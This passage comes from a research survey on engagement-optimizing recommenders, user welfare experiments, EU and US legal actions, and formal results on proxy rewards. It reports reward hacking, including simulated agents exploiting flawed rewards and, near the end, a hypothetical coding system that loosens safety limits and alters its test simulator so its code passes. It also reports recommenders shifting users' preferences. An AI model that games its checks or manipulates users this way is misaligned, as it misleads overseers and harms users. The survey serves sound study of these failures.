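The long-horizon system got higher engagement by shifting users' preferences toward ones that were easy to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-horizon system shifted preferences in the same direction, but by less, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

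Training on all three scores largely prevented the shift, but engagement fell by 30% compared with the unrestricted long-horizon system. Engagement was even lower than with the short-sighted system, and a company might be reluctant to accept that. Neither comparison is a true measure of welfare. People have good reasons to change their minds, and a system that kept everyone's tastes fixed would also serve them badly. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure as a reason to investigate.

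### What simulated users can and cannot prove

In all three studies, the researchers wrote the rules by which users changed. Krueger and colleagues state that the shift is built into their news simulation, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarized. But in a 2020 experiment by Levy, included in Stray's reading list, people who followed opposing news sources on Facebook for a month became slightly less polarized. If that response is typical, showing people opposing views would not produce the polarization that the simulated recommender exploited.

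Sparr's 2022 thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, states that it does not prove current systems manipulate users, or even that they could. Its simulations show only that a system may learn to influence users without being asked to, if doing so raises the reward and the training method can discover this. They do not show how often influencing real people would raise the reward, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of unwanted influence in practice.

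The lack of evidence is partly due to a lack of measurement. The YouTube test of SlateQ reported longer engagement, which could have occurred because the system found more satisfying videos or because it made viewers easier to satisfy. Surveying the same viewers' interests before and after the test might have helped distinguish between these explanations.

Outside audits have focused on whether YouTube leads people towards extreme politics, and their results conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues found that many people who commented on milder channels later commented on more extreme ones, but comments cannot show that recommendations caused the move. Ledwich and Zaitsev traced recommendations between political categories and concluded that the recommendations favoured mainstream channels. However, they studied recommendations to logged-out visitors, which leaves out most personalization. Hosseinmardi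 and colleagues found that far-right viewing on YouTube fitted people's wider habits on the web, which suggests that many viewers arrived with those tastes.

When YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations of channels they did not subscribe to. The recommender had evidently been supplying much of that viewing, though the figure doesn't show whether it changed anyone's opinions. Goodrow cites recent studies as evidence that recommendations do not steer viewers towards extremes, but an audit carried out after the change can't establish what the earlier version did.

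These audits are also a poor test of user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it. A recommender could make people more predictable by turning them into devoted fans of cooking videos, and an audit of political extremism would not detect that change.

### Regulators and courts

By 2026 European regulators were treating the design of a feed as a risk in itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do this for its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It suggested disabling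 endless scrolling after a time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

Later findings, on 6 November, dealt more directly with the measure TikTok uses to choose videos. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the feed shows people more of whatever kind of video they interact with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials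 described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok rejected these findings too. The February and November findings are both preliminary, and the company could face a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

Stated preferences may be hard to collect. At a workshop Stray describes, people who run recommenders said that only 1% or 2% of their users ever adjust a control. The Commission considers TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective, so a better button might help, but most users would probably still leave the settings alone. The November findings also make design harder to separate from content, because the harm they describe depends on what the repeated videos are about.

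The line matters more in the United States, because a 1996 law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. People who said social media had harmed them as children therefore sued over its design. In late 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles allowed a jury to consider whether features such as endless scrolling had caused harm independently of the posts. The jury found in 2026 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It also found Google, which owns YouTube, liable.

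Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict, which concerned one young woman who said she became addicted as a child. A jury's decision about one person is weak evidence of how these features affect users on average. But unless a higher court disagrees, the verdict means a company can be liable for how it keeps people watching even if every video it shows is lawful. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July 2026 and YouTube followed within days.

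## What experiments have measured about user welfare

To learn how a feature affects users on average, researchers need a randomized experiment and a measure of welfare other than time spent on the service. Different welfare measures sometimes give different results.

### Surveys, prices and plans

The simplest method is to ask people how they feel, typically how often they felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Researchers report changes in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group past another 2.4% of its members.

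Economists often prefer to measure welfare by asking people how much money they would need to give up a service for a few weeks, and then holding some of them to their answers. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this before paying people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus.

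A third method uses choices people make in advance. Someone who plans on Sunday to spend half an hour a day on Instagram, but spends two hours there on Monday, has made two conflicting choices. Researchers usually trust the earlier one, because temptation has less influence on a plan. If people also pay for a tool that enforces the plan, they probably mean it. But plans can be wrong too, for example if the person forgot how tiring Mondays are.

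The measures conflicted in the 2020 study. People who had wanted about $100 to leave Facebook reported feeling slightly better after leaving. Some may have overestimated how much they would miss it, since they put a lower price on Facebook afterwards. But the well-being questions also left out things people value, such as knowledge of the news, which fell among those who left.

The amount people want to be paid to quit social media can also reflect the disadvantage of being the only one to leave. A student might want $50 to quit alone and still prefer that the whole class quit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song describe research by Bursztyn and colleagues in which users valued social media positively when they considered only themselves, but the total became negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users.

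### How viewing can rise while benefit falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company that cared only about its users' welfare could still harm them if it judged their welfare by their behaviour. They compare the company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may love chips, or they may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

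In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and, when the impulsive self loses interest, whether to leave. Only the reflective self's gains count as benefit. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self still wants to watch.
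- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

The reflective self has had enough after 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then prolongs the session by p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those wastes time worth W. So

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

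benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The reflective self then wants 10 items, which bring a benefit of 10 × 0.5 = 5.

| Chance that an item hooks the user, p | Items watched | Benefit if v stays at 1.5 | Benefit if v rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
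| 0.75 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 15 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, the company makes its videos harder to stop watching but no better. Viewing rises by half while the benefit falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that if only p changes, the value of p that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

The last column assumes that more gripping videos are also more valuable, with v equal to 1.5 + 0.4p. Under this assumption, benefit rises and then falls. The company sees the same viewing figures in both cases, so it can't use them to tell which case it is in. It can't rely on departures as a warning either, because users leave only when visiting has become worse than staying away.

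Autoplay resembles an increase in p, since it makes continuing the default. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that its effect depends on what the service plays, just as automatic refills would affect people eating chips and people eating salad differently. The model leaves out the effort that autoplay saves, and it assumes that people know what a typical visit is worth to them, which is doubtful. It shows that engagement and welfare can move in opposite directions, but experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

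### Leaving social media or cutting back

Three large American experiments tested what happens when people give up social media or use less of it. In the first, Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections. In the second, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested deactivating Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 presidential election (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). In the third, first described in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the researchers paid some people to use social media less and let some set their own time limits.

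| What changed | People in the experiment | Duration | Change in reported well-being (standard deviations) | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook off, 2018 | 2,897 | 4 weeks | +0.09 | Unlikely |
| Facebook off, 2020 | 19,857 | 5 extra weeks | +0.060 | Very unlikely (p < 0.001) |
| Instagram off, 2020 | 15,585 | 5 extra weeks | +0.041 | Unclear (p = 0.016 before adjustment) |
| Payment for less use, 2020 | 1,933 | 3 weeks | +0.09 | Unlikely |
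| Optional time limits, 2020 | Same 1,933 | Up to 6 weeks | +0.04 | Quite possibly |

In the last column, p is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large. The experiments used different survey questions, so their results are only roughly comparable.

The effects are small. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, and leaving Facebook in 2020 had about 22% of that effect. The Instagram result is also uncertain. The researchers examined 61 outcomes, most of them political, and examining more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look impressive by chance. After they adjusted for this, the p-value rose from 0.016 to 0.14. An earlier experiment by Mosquera and colleagues, in which 151 people went without Facebook for a week, found an improvement of only 0.02 standard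 deviations, which could easily have been chance.

In the 2020 deactivation experiment, the comparison group also deactivated, but for only one week, so everyone knew they were in a study about leaving social media. Meta supplied the data and some of the researchers, but it could not block publication, and the independent academics had the final say on the analysis. The main weakness is that fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. People who agree to leave Facebook for $25 a week may be those with the least to lose by leaving.

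The effects also varied between groups. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger users, while the gain from leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the differences are tentative and need further study.

In 2018, people who left Facebook reported watching more television alone and seeing more of their friends and family. In 2020, the researchers tracked some participants' phones and found less change in how they spent their time. Leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram cut its use by 20 minutes a day and made no clear difference to the total. Much of the freed time went to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, which also have endless scrolling or autoplay. The 2020 results therefore mostly compare one app with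 its rivals, and would miss any harm common to all of them.

### How much use people would rather avoid

The digital addiction experiment dealt more directly with unwanted use. Participants installed an app that timed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, some earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, which fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used these apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests social media use is partly a habit.

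Other participants were given a tool for setting daily limits that took effect the next day. Without being paid to do so, 89% set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who were happy with their use would have little reason to pay for a tool that blocks it. But the surveys guided people through setting limits, and Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that only offering the tool would probably have had a smaller effect.

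The researchers then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is nearly twice the reduction that the limits achieved, perhaps partly because people underestimated how much they would use their phones and so set generous limits. The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, so the 16% fall is better evidence of what people choose when they are offered limits.

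For 22% of participants, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day, but for 13% they added more than 100. A service that measured only average use would miss both groups. The researchers estimated an average loss of $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for American social media users. That is well below the estimates above of the surplus people get from a single large platform, so people can overuse a service and still be better off with it than without it.

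In the surveys, people who reduced their use reported that they found it easier to concentrate and lost less sleep to their phones. But neither the payments nor the limits had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

### Changing the order of the feed

Deactivating a service removes the friends, the posts and the software together, but other experiments changed only the ranking. Before the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual personalized one. The three-month test included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the services, but their political attitudes, polarization and knowledge did not change significantly.

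People may have used the personalized feed more because its posts were more interesting (a higher v, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms) or because it was harder to put down (a higher p), so the drop in use does not show that it served them better. The experiment did show that a company could remove personalized ranking for three months without the large political effects that some critics of feeds expected.

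A study of Twitter came closer to measuring what people want. In early 2023, Milli and colleagues asked about 800 users to rate posts that Twitter's ranking had chosen for them, along with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents. Users slightly preferred its choices overall, but not its choice of political posts. Ratings of single posts don't measure the effects of months of reading, but they suggest that the same ranking can serve a user well on one subject and badly on another.

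Gauthier and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 5,000 American users of the same service, by then called X. For seven weeks in 2023, they gave each user either the personalized feed or the newest-first feed. Switching from newest-first to personalized increased users' engagement and moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. A likely reason is that the personalized feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the newest-first feed.

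This asymmetry is a problem for many experiments in this field, because most of them remove something people have used for years. If a feature has already changed whom people follow or what they enjoy, removing it for a month may have little effect even though adding it had a large one.

The content of the feed can also affect people within days. Before the 2024 election, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for 10 days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people warmer towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had roughly the opposite effect. The change is small, and warmth towards opponents is only one part of welfare. Overall, the evidence on social feeds is more mixed than the evidence from Wayfair, where personalized rankings increased consumer surplus.

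### Switching off a single feature

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested autoplay on 76 American Netflix users. All of them were already moderate or heavy viewers, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, and half turned autoplay off. The researchers compared each participant's viewing with their own records from the previous six months.

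Without autoplay, people watched 21 fewer minutes of Netflix a day on average, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. They took about 24 seconds longer between episodes but came back to the service just as often. These results fit the two-selves model, in which autoplay prolongs a session without making the service more valuable. But they would also fit if people wanted to watch more and the extra clicks put them off.

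The result is less certain than the precise figures make it look. Each group had only about 38 people, so a few unusual viewers could change the averages a good deal. Participants also knew they had turned autoplay off, which may have made them pay more attention to their viewing. The measured effects concern only viewing time, so we can't tell from them whether people missed the 21 minutes.

In a two-week experiment published in 2019, Fitz and colleagues had 237 phone users in India receive their notifications as usual, in batches, or not at all. Those who got three batches a day reported a better mood, better concentration and more control over their phones. Those who got none gained little and felt more anxious about missing something. If the aim had been only to reduce interruptions, removing all notifications would have looked best, although people did better with three batches a day.

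This experiment delayed messages from friends and colleagues along with the alerts apps send to bring people back. It therefore supports giving people more control over when notifications arrive, but it can't show how much harm an app does by adding one more kind of alert.

The time limits in the digital addiction experiment are probably the nearest equivalent to a limit on scrolling, since both interrupt a session that would otherwise continue. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the limits. Some people could extend a limit at once, as the built-in tools on most phones allow, while others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, or could not extend it at all. A short wait may be enough if temptation fades quickly, and it still lets someone finish an urgent conversation.

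These limits worked on people who had chosen them. If TikTok had to disable endless scrolling after a time, as the European Commission has suggested, the compulsory stop would also interrupt people who were happy to continue. About 42% of participants did not want to change their phone use, and they might well find such a stop annoying.

### Reminders to go to bed

Companies sometimes add actions meant to reduce use. One of China's largest short-video services, with more than 400 million daily users, did so from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the service raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users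 with 100,000 others.

That week, users in the reminder group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more time overall. Only 18% of them received a reminder, compared with 2% of the other group, so the effect on those who received one must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that a reminder increased recipients' late-night use by 93%.

Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use in the reminder group was still 3.6% higher, although the increase in total use had faded. The published margins of error are too narrow because they were calculated as if eight days of one person's viewing came from eight different people. But even if each person's days were perfectly correlated, the increase in late-night use during the campaign would be between about 12% and 17%.

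Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to the data the reminders gave the recommender on whether some users liked celebrity videos. It had little such data before because it had rarely shown those users celebrity videos. Afterwards the feed contained more celebrity entertainment and other subjects that celebrity fans watch, such as games, anime and sports, and fewer videos about books, news and cars. These changes persisted for weeks after the service stopped promoting the reminders, which would be hard to explain if people had just found the reminders amusing.

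The researchers regard this as an improvement in matching videos to users, and people did watch a higher share of what the service showed them. But the researchers measured only use, so the videos may have been more valuable or just harder to stop watching. The time of day suggests that the extra viewing had some downside, since many people who watch more videos at 3 a.m. will sleep less.

This is one of the best experiments available on an added action, because the service assigned the action at random and left the recommender's scoring otherwise unchanged. The campaign's designers wanted to reduce late-night use, but the recommender continued to learn from whatever people watched, including the reminders themselves, and could not count a viewer going to bed as a success. The campaign would have looked successful if it had been evaluated only by how many people saw the reminders.

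### Why single features are hard to test

Some of the harm from social media seems not to depend on features added later. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health, though Facebook then had no news feed or autoplay. The study was not a randomized experiment, but it is a good reason not to attribute the whole effect of leaving Facebook to the actions its software gained later.

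Testing those actions separately takes far more people than testing a whole service. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, in standard deviations, with the usual 5% standard of significance, an experiment needs roughly

people per group = 15.7 / d².

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.06, like that of leaving Facebook, takes about 4,400 people per group. If a single feature accounted for a sixth of that effect, or 0.01, detecting it would take about 157,000 people per group. With 38 people per group, the Netflix experiment could reliably have detected only an effect on well-being of at least about 0.64, more than twice that of the average psychological treatment. Data on each person's earlier mood would reduce the number of people needed somewhat, but most university researchers still couldn't recruit enough.

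Changes in use are easier to detect than changes in mood, which helps explain why small studies so often measure use. A large service could test both in a week or two by randomly turning autoplay and notifications on or off, separately and together, and surveying a sample of each group. The Chinese service assigned its reminders to tens of millions of people. For this reason, Allcott and colleagues call for better access to platform data for independent researchers.

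These experiments also suggest a distinction between addictive features and engaging ones. Both raise viewing time, but people choosing in advance would want less of an addictive feature and more of an engaging one. A service could test autoplay this way by asking users on Sunday whether they want it on for the coming week, then turning it on or off at random. The extra viewing would probably be a benefit if it came mostly from people who had asked for autoplay. If it came mostly from people who had asked for autoplay to be off, the service would have good evidence that it was treating harmful viewing as a gain.

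## Formal results and laboratory tests on wider action sets

Researchers who experiment on live services have to estimate how well off users are from surveys, prices or plans. In a mathematical model or a simulation, they write the true objective themselves, so they can measure exactly what happens to it when a system gains new actions. However, the results depend on rules the researchers chose.

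### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the general form of the model that Neth used for happiness and beauty. It allows any number of valued attributes, each with its own minimum, that draw on limited resources. The proxy depends on only some of these attributes, and the system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

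Their main example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

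| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps people at first and then harms them. The attributes that the proxy omits end at their floors. Suppose the system has settled on a state in which well-being, an omitted attribute, is still above its floor. Lowering well-being slightly would free some attention to spend on revenue, which would raise the proxy, so the system cannot have settled there.

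The argument assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, which is often false. For example, a better battery can increase both a shop's revenue and the customer's benefit. The argument also assumes that the system can make any trade the resources allow and never stops optimizing early. A recommender that only orders a list has few ways to trade away its users' well-being, but each added action brings it closer to the system in the model.

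Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the floors are low enough. This theorem requires that, for any level of value, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Neth objects that the condition excludes every true objective with a worst possible value, although proxies can fail under those objectives too.

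The model also suggests two remedies. The first is to make the system hold the omitted attributes constant, which amounts to taking actions away from it. Every gain in a suitably written proxy is then a real gain. The second is for people to keep rewriting the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most to them at the moment. This works if the system takes small steps and never wastes what it takes from the omitted attributes. If it might, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

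### More tools and more unchecked qualities

In Wang and Huang's model, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers falls towards zero if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Their equations do not prove that the damage must also grow.

The damage depends on how the evaluation spreads its reward. Suppose the system gives equal weight to what the evaluation rewards and what people value, all qualities matter equally, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The table shows the total quality achieved, as a share of the best possible, for a team that writes three checks per tool.

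| Tools | Qualities checked | If each check keeps the same weight | If the checks carry the reward for all qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 of 55 | 95% | 91% |
| 40 | 120 of 820 | 96% | 64% |
| 400 | 1,200 of 80,200 | 99% | 24% |

In the third column, the checks become too small a part of the system's objective to distort its work much. In the last column, a shrinking set of checks determines the whole score, and the unchecked work suffers badly. Low coverage alone does not make a system worse, but many real evaluations produce a single overall score and so resemble the last column.

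### Sudden shifts in simulated traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid. They used reinforcement learning to train neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting, and compared the proxy reward with the true reward across network sizes.

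| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
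| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The clearest case is a car that has to join a busy highway from a ramp, where the reward is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Large networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, which can raise the average. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 24 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 27, and the average over all 20 is 25.65. But the stopped car never reaches its destination, so the average commute becomes far longer.

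Networks below a certain size behaved acceptably, but larger ones followed a different plan that sharply lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have given little warning of it. The change came from a stronger optimizer rather than a wider action set, since large and small networks could accelerate and brake in the same ways.

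The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted network. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best score on any task was about 89%, but each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

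### Finer control of the same cars

One of Pan and colleagues' experiments widened the action set. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the acceleration the network chose to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then made the step smaller. Halving the step keeps every available acceleration and adds new ones in between. The network stayed the same size. As the step shrank, the proxy reward remained roughly level while the true reward fell.

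A company that watched only the proxy would have seen nothing wrong. This is fairly direct evidence that extra actions can do harm even when the measure stays the same, but it comes from one simulated setting. The extra actions also gave finer control of acceleration rather than a new kind of action, such as closing the ramp or charging drivers to use it.

The level proxy is also a little puzzling. The shop's software switched to the pre-ticked warranty because it earned more, but here the extra precision earned the system almost nothing. Perhaps many policies had nearly the same score, and training with finer control happened to settle on a worse one. If so, a wider action set can harm people even when the new actions offer no reward for harming them.

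### Correlation under a reference policy

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic while people drive normally, because higher speeds usually go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. A measure counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward is above zero over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. In the traffic simulation, average speed counts as a proxy when the reference policy is a model of human driving, and the blocked ramp counts as reward hacking.

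The definition leads to a guarantee. Write π₀ for the reference policy and π for the new one. As before, P is average proxy reward and T is average true reward. Their standard deviations under the reference policy are σ_P and σ_T. Then

[T(π) − T(π₀)] / σ_T ≥ (1/r) × { [P(π) − P(π₀)] / σ_P − √[(1 − r²) × χ²] }.

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. If the new policy spends a share m(x) of its time on each combination x of situation and action, and the old one spent m₀(x), then

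χ² = Σ m(x)² / m₀(x) − 1.

The reasoning behind the guarantee takes three steps:

1. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their old averages. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, which has a variance of 1 − r² and no correlation with the true reward.
2. Any gain in the proxy is therefore r times the gain in true reward, plus a change in the average remainder.
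3. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), that change is at most √[(1 − r²) × χ²]. Subtracting it from the proxy's gain and dividing by r gives the guarantee.

The shop's offers make good test cases. B, A and C are the three original offers, and D is the warranty.

| Offers under the reference policy | New policy | Correlation, r | χ² | Guaranteed change in benefit | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
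| B, A and C equally often | Always C | 0.98 | 2 | At least +1.22 | +1.33 |
| B, A and C 33% each, D 1% | Always D | 0.74 | 99 | No worse than −5.77 | −4.62 |
| B, A and C equally often | Always D | 0.98 | Infinite | None | −4.67 |

The last row applies to a shop that has just gained the ability to edit its order form. The warranty has zero probability in the old data, so computing χ² requires dividing by zero, and Laidlaw and colleagues exclude policies that include it from their theorem, however high the correlation is. If the shop had offered the warranty to 1% of customers and measured how they fared, the correlation would have fallen to 0.74 and the results would have shown that switching could be harmful.

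### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

Based on the guarantee, a system could be trained to maximize the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Companies that train chat assistants on human ratings already use a related penalty on changes in the probability of each action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalizing changes in the situations the system reaches instead, because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step can push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

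They compared the penalties in simulations, including three that Pan and colleagues had used. In a fourth, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on situations and actions reached |
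|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The new penalty did better than the usual one in all four simulations. The usual one barely improved on the reference policy for COVID-19 and did slightly worse than it for insulin. But the table reports each penalty at the strength that earned the most true reward, which a designer could not observe in practice. The choice of true reward also differs between papers. In the same insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true objective and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true objective and used a proxy that favoured saving money.

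The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for an assistant that gives a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once assistants hold long conversations or use tools. A new tool poses a further problem, because a strict penalty on χ² would rule out any action that the reference policy never took. It would stop the shop from using the warranty, but also from using the useful bundle, since the reference policy had never used either.

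### Rewarding a step towards the goal

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding progress. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a world with a start, a halfway point and a goal. To the designer, the start is worth 0, the halfway point is worth −1, and the goal is worth a large positive amount. At the start and the halfway point, the system can choose to move or stay. After reaching the goal, it returns to the start, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can move on.

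Suppose the prize is 100 and an attempt to leave the start succeeds 1% of the time. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it scores the halfway point at 5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, a full round scores 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the halfway point scores 5 per step, so the system stays there. The designer then loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

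If the system couldn't stay at the halfway point, the same proxy would lead it around the full loop, and the designer would earn 0.97 per step. The harm therefore requires both an error in the proxy and an action that lets the system exploit it. Adding a "stay" action to a system that had always worked well would make a previously harmless error serious.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for this small world, covering proxies that mix the true reward with the rewards a person expects to follow. If the expected rewards have any weight in the mixture, however small, the system ends up at the halfway point when the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough. Learning a reward from people's choices can create such a mixture, because someone who compares two short clips of a system at work may prefer the one that seems about to succeed.

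Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a system trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. The therapist earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute and loses the patient once treatment succeeds, so it never moves on to longer exercises. They acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-place world, but they expect trouble in other settings where a system can rarely revisit the best states and can easily linger in poor ones that lead to them.

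### The right amount of capability

The designer of the three-place world could repair the proxy by changing one number. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a complex world has too many possible failures to repair in advance. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the system brings them about.

One example is a coding system for an electricity company, which earns reward for preventing outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the sensor limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The danger comes from the system's competence, since a system that acted at random would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

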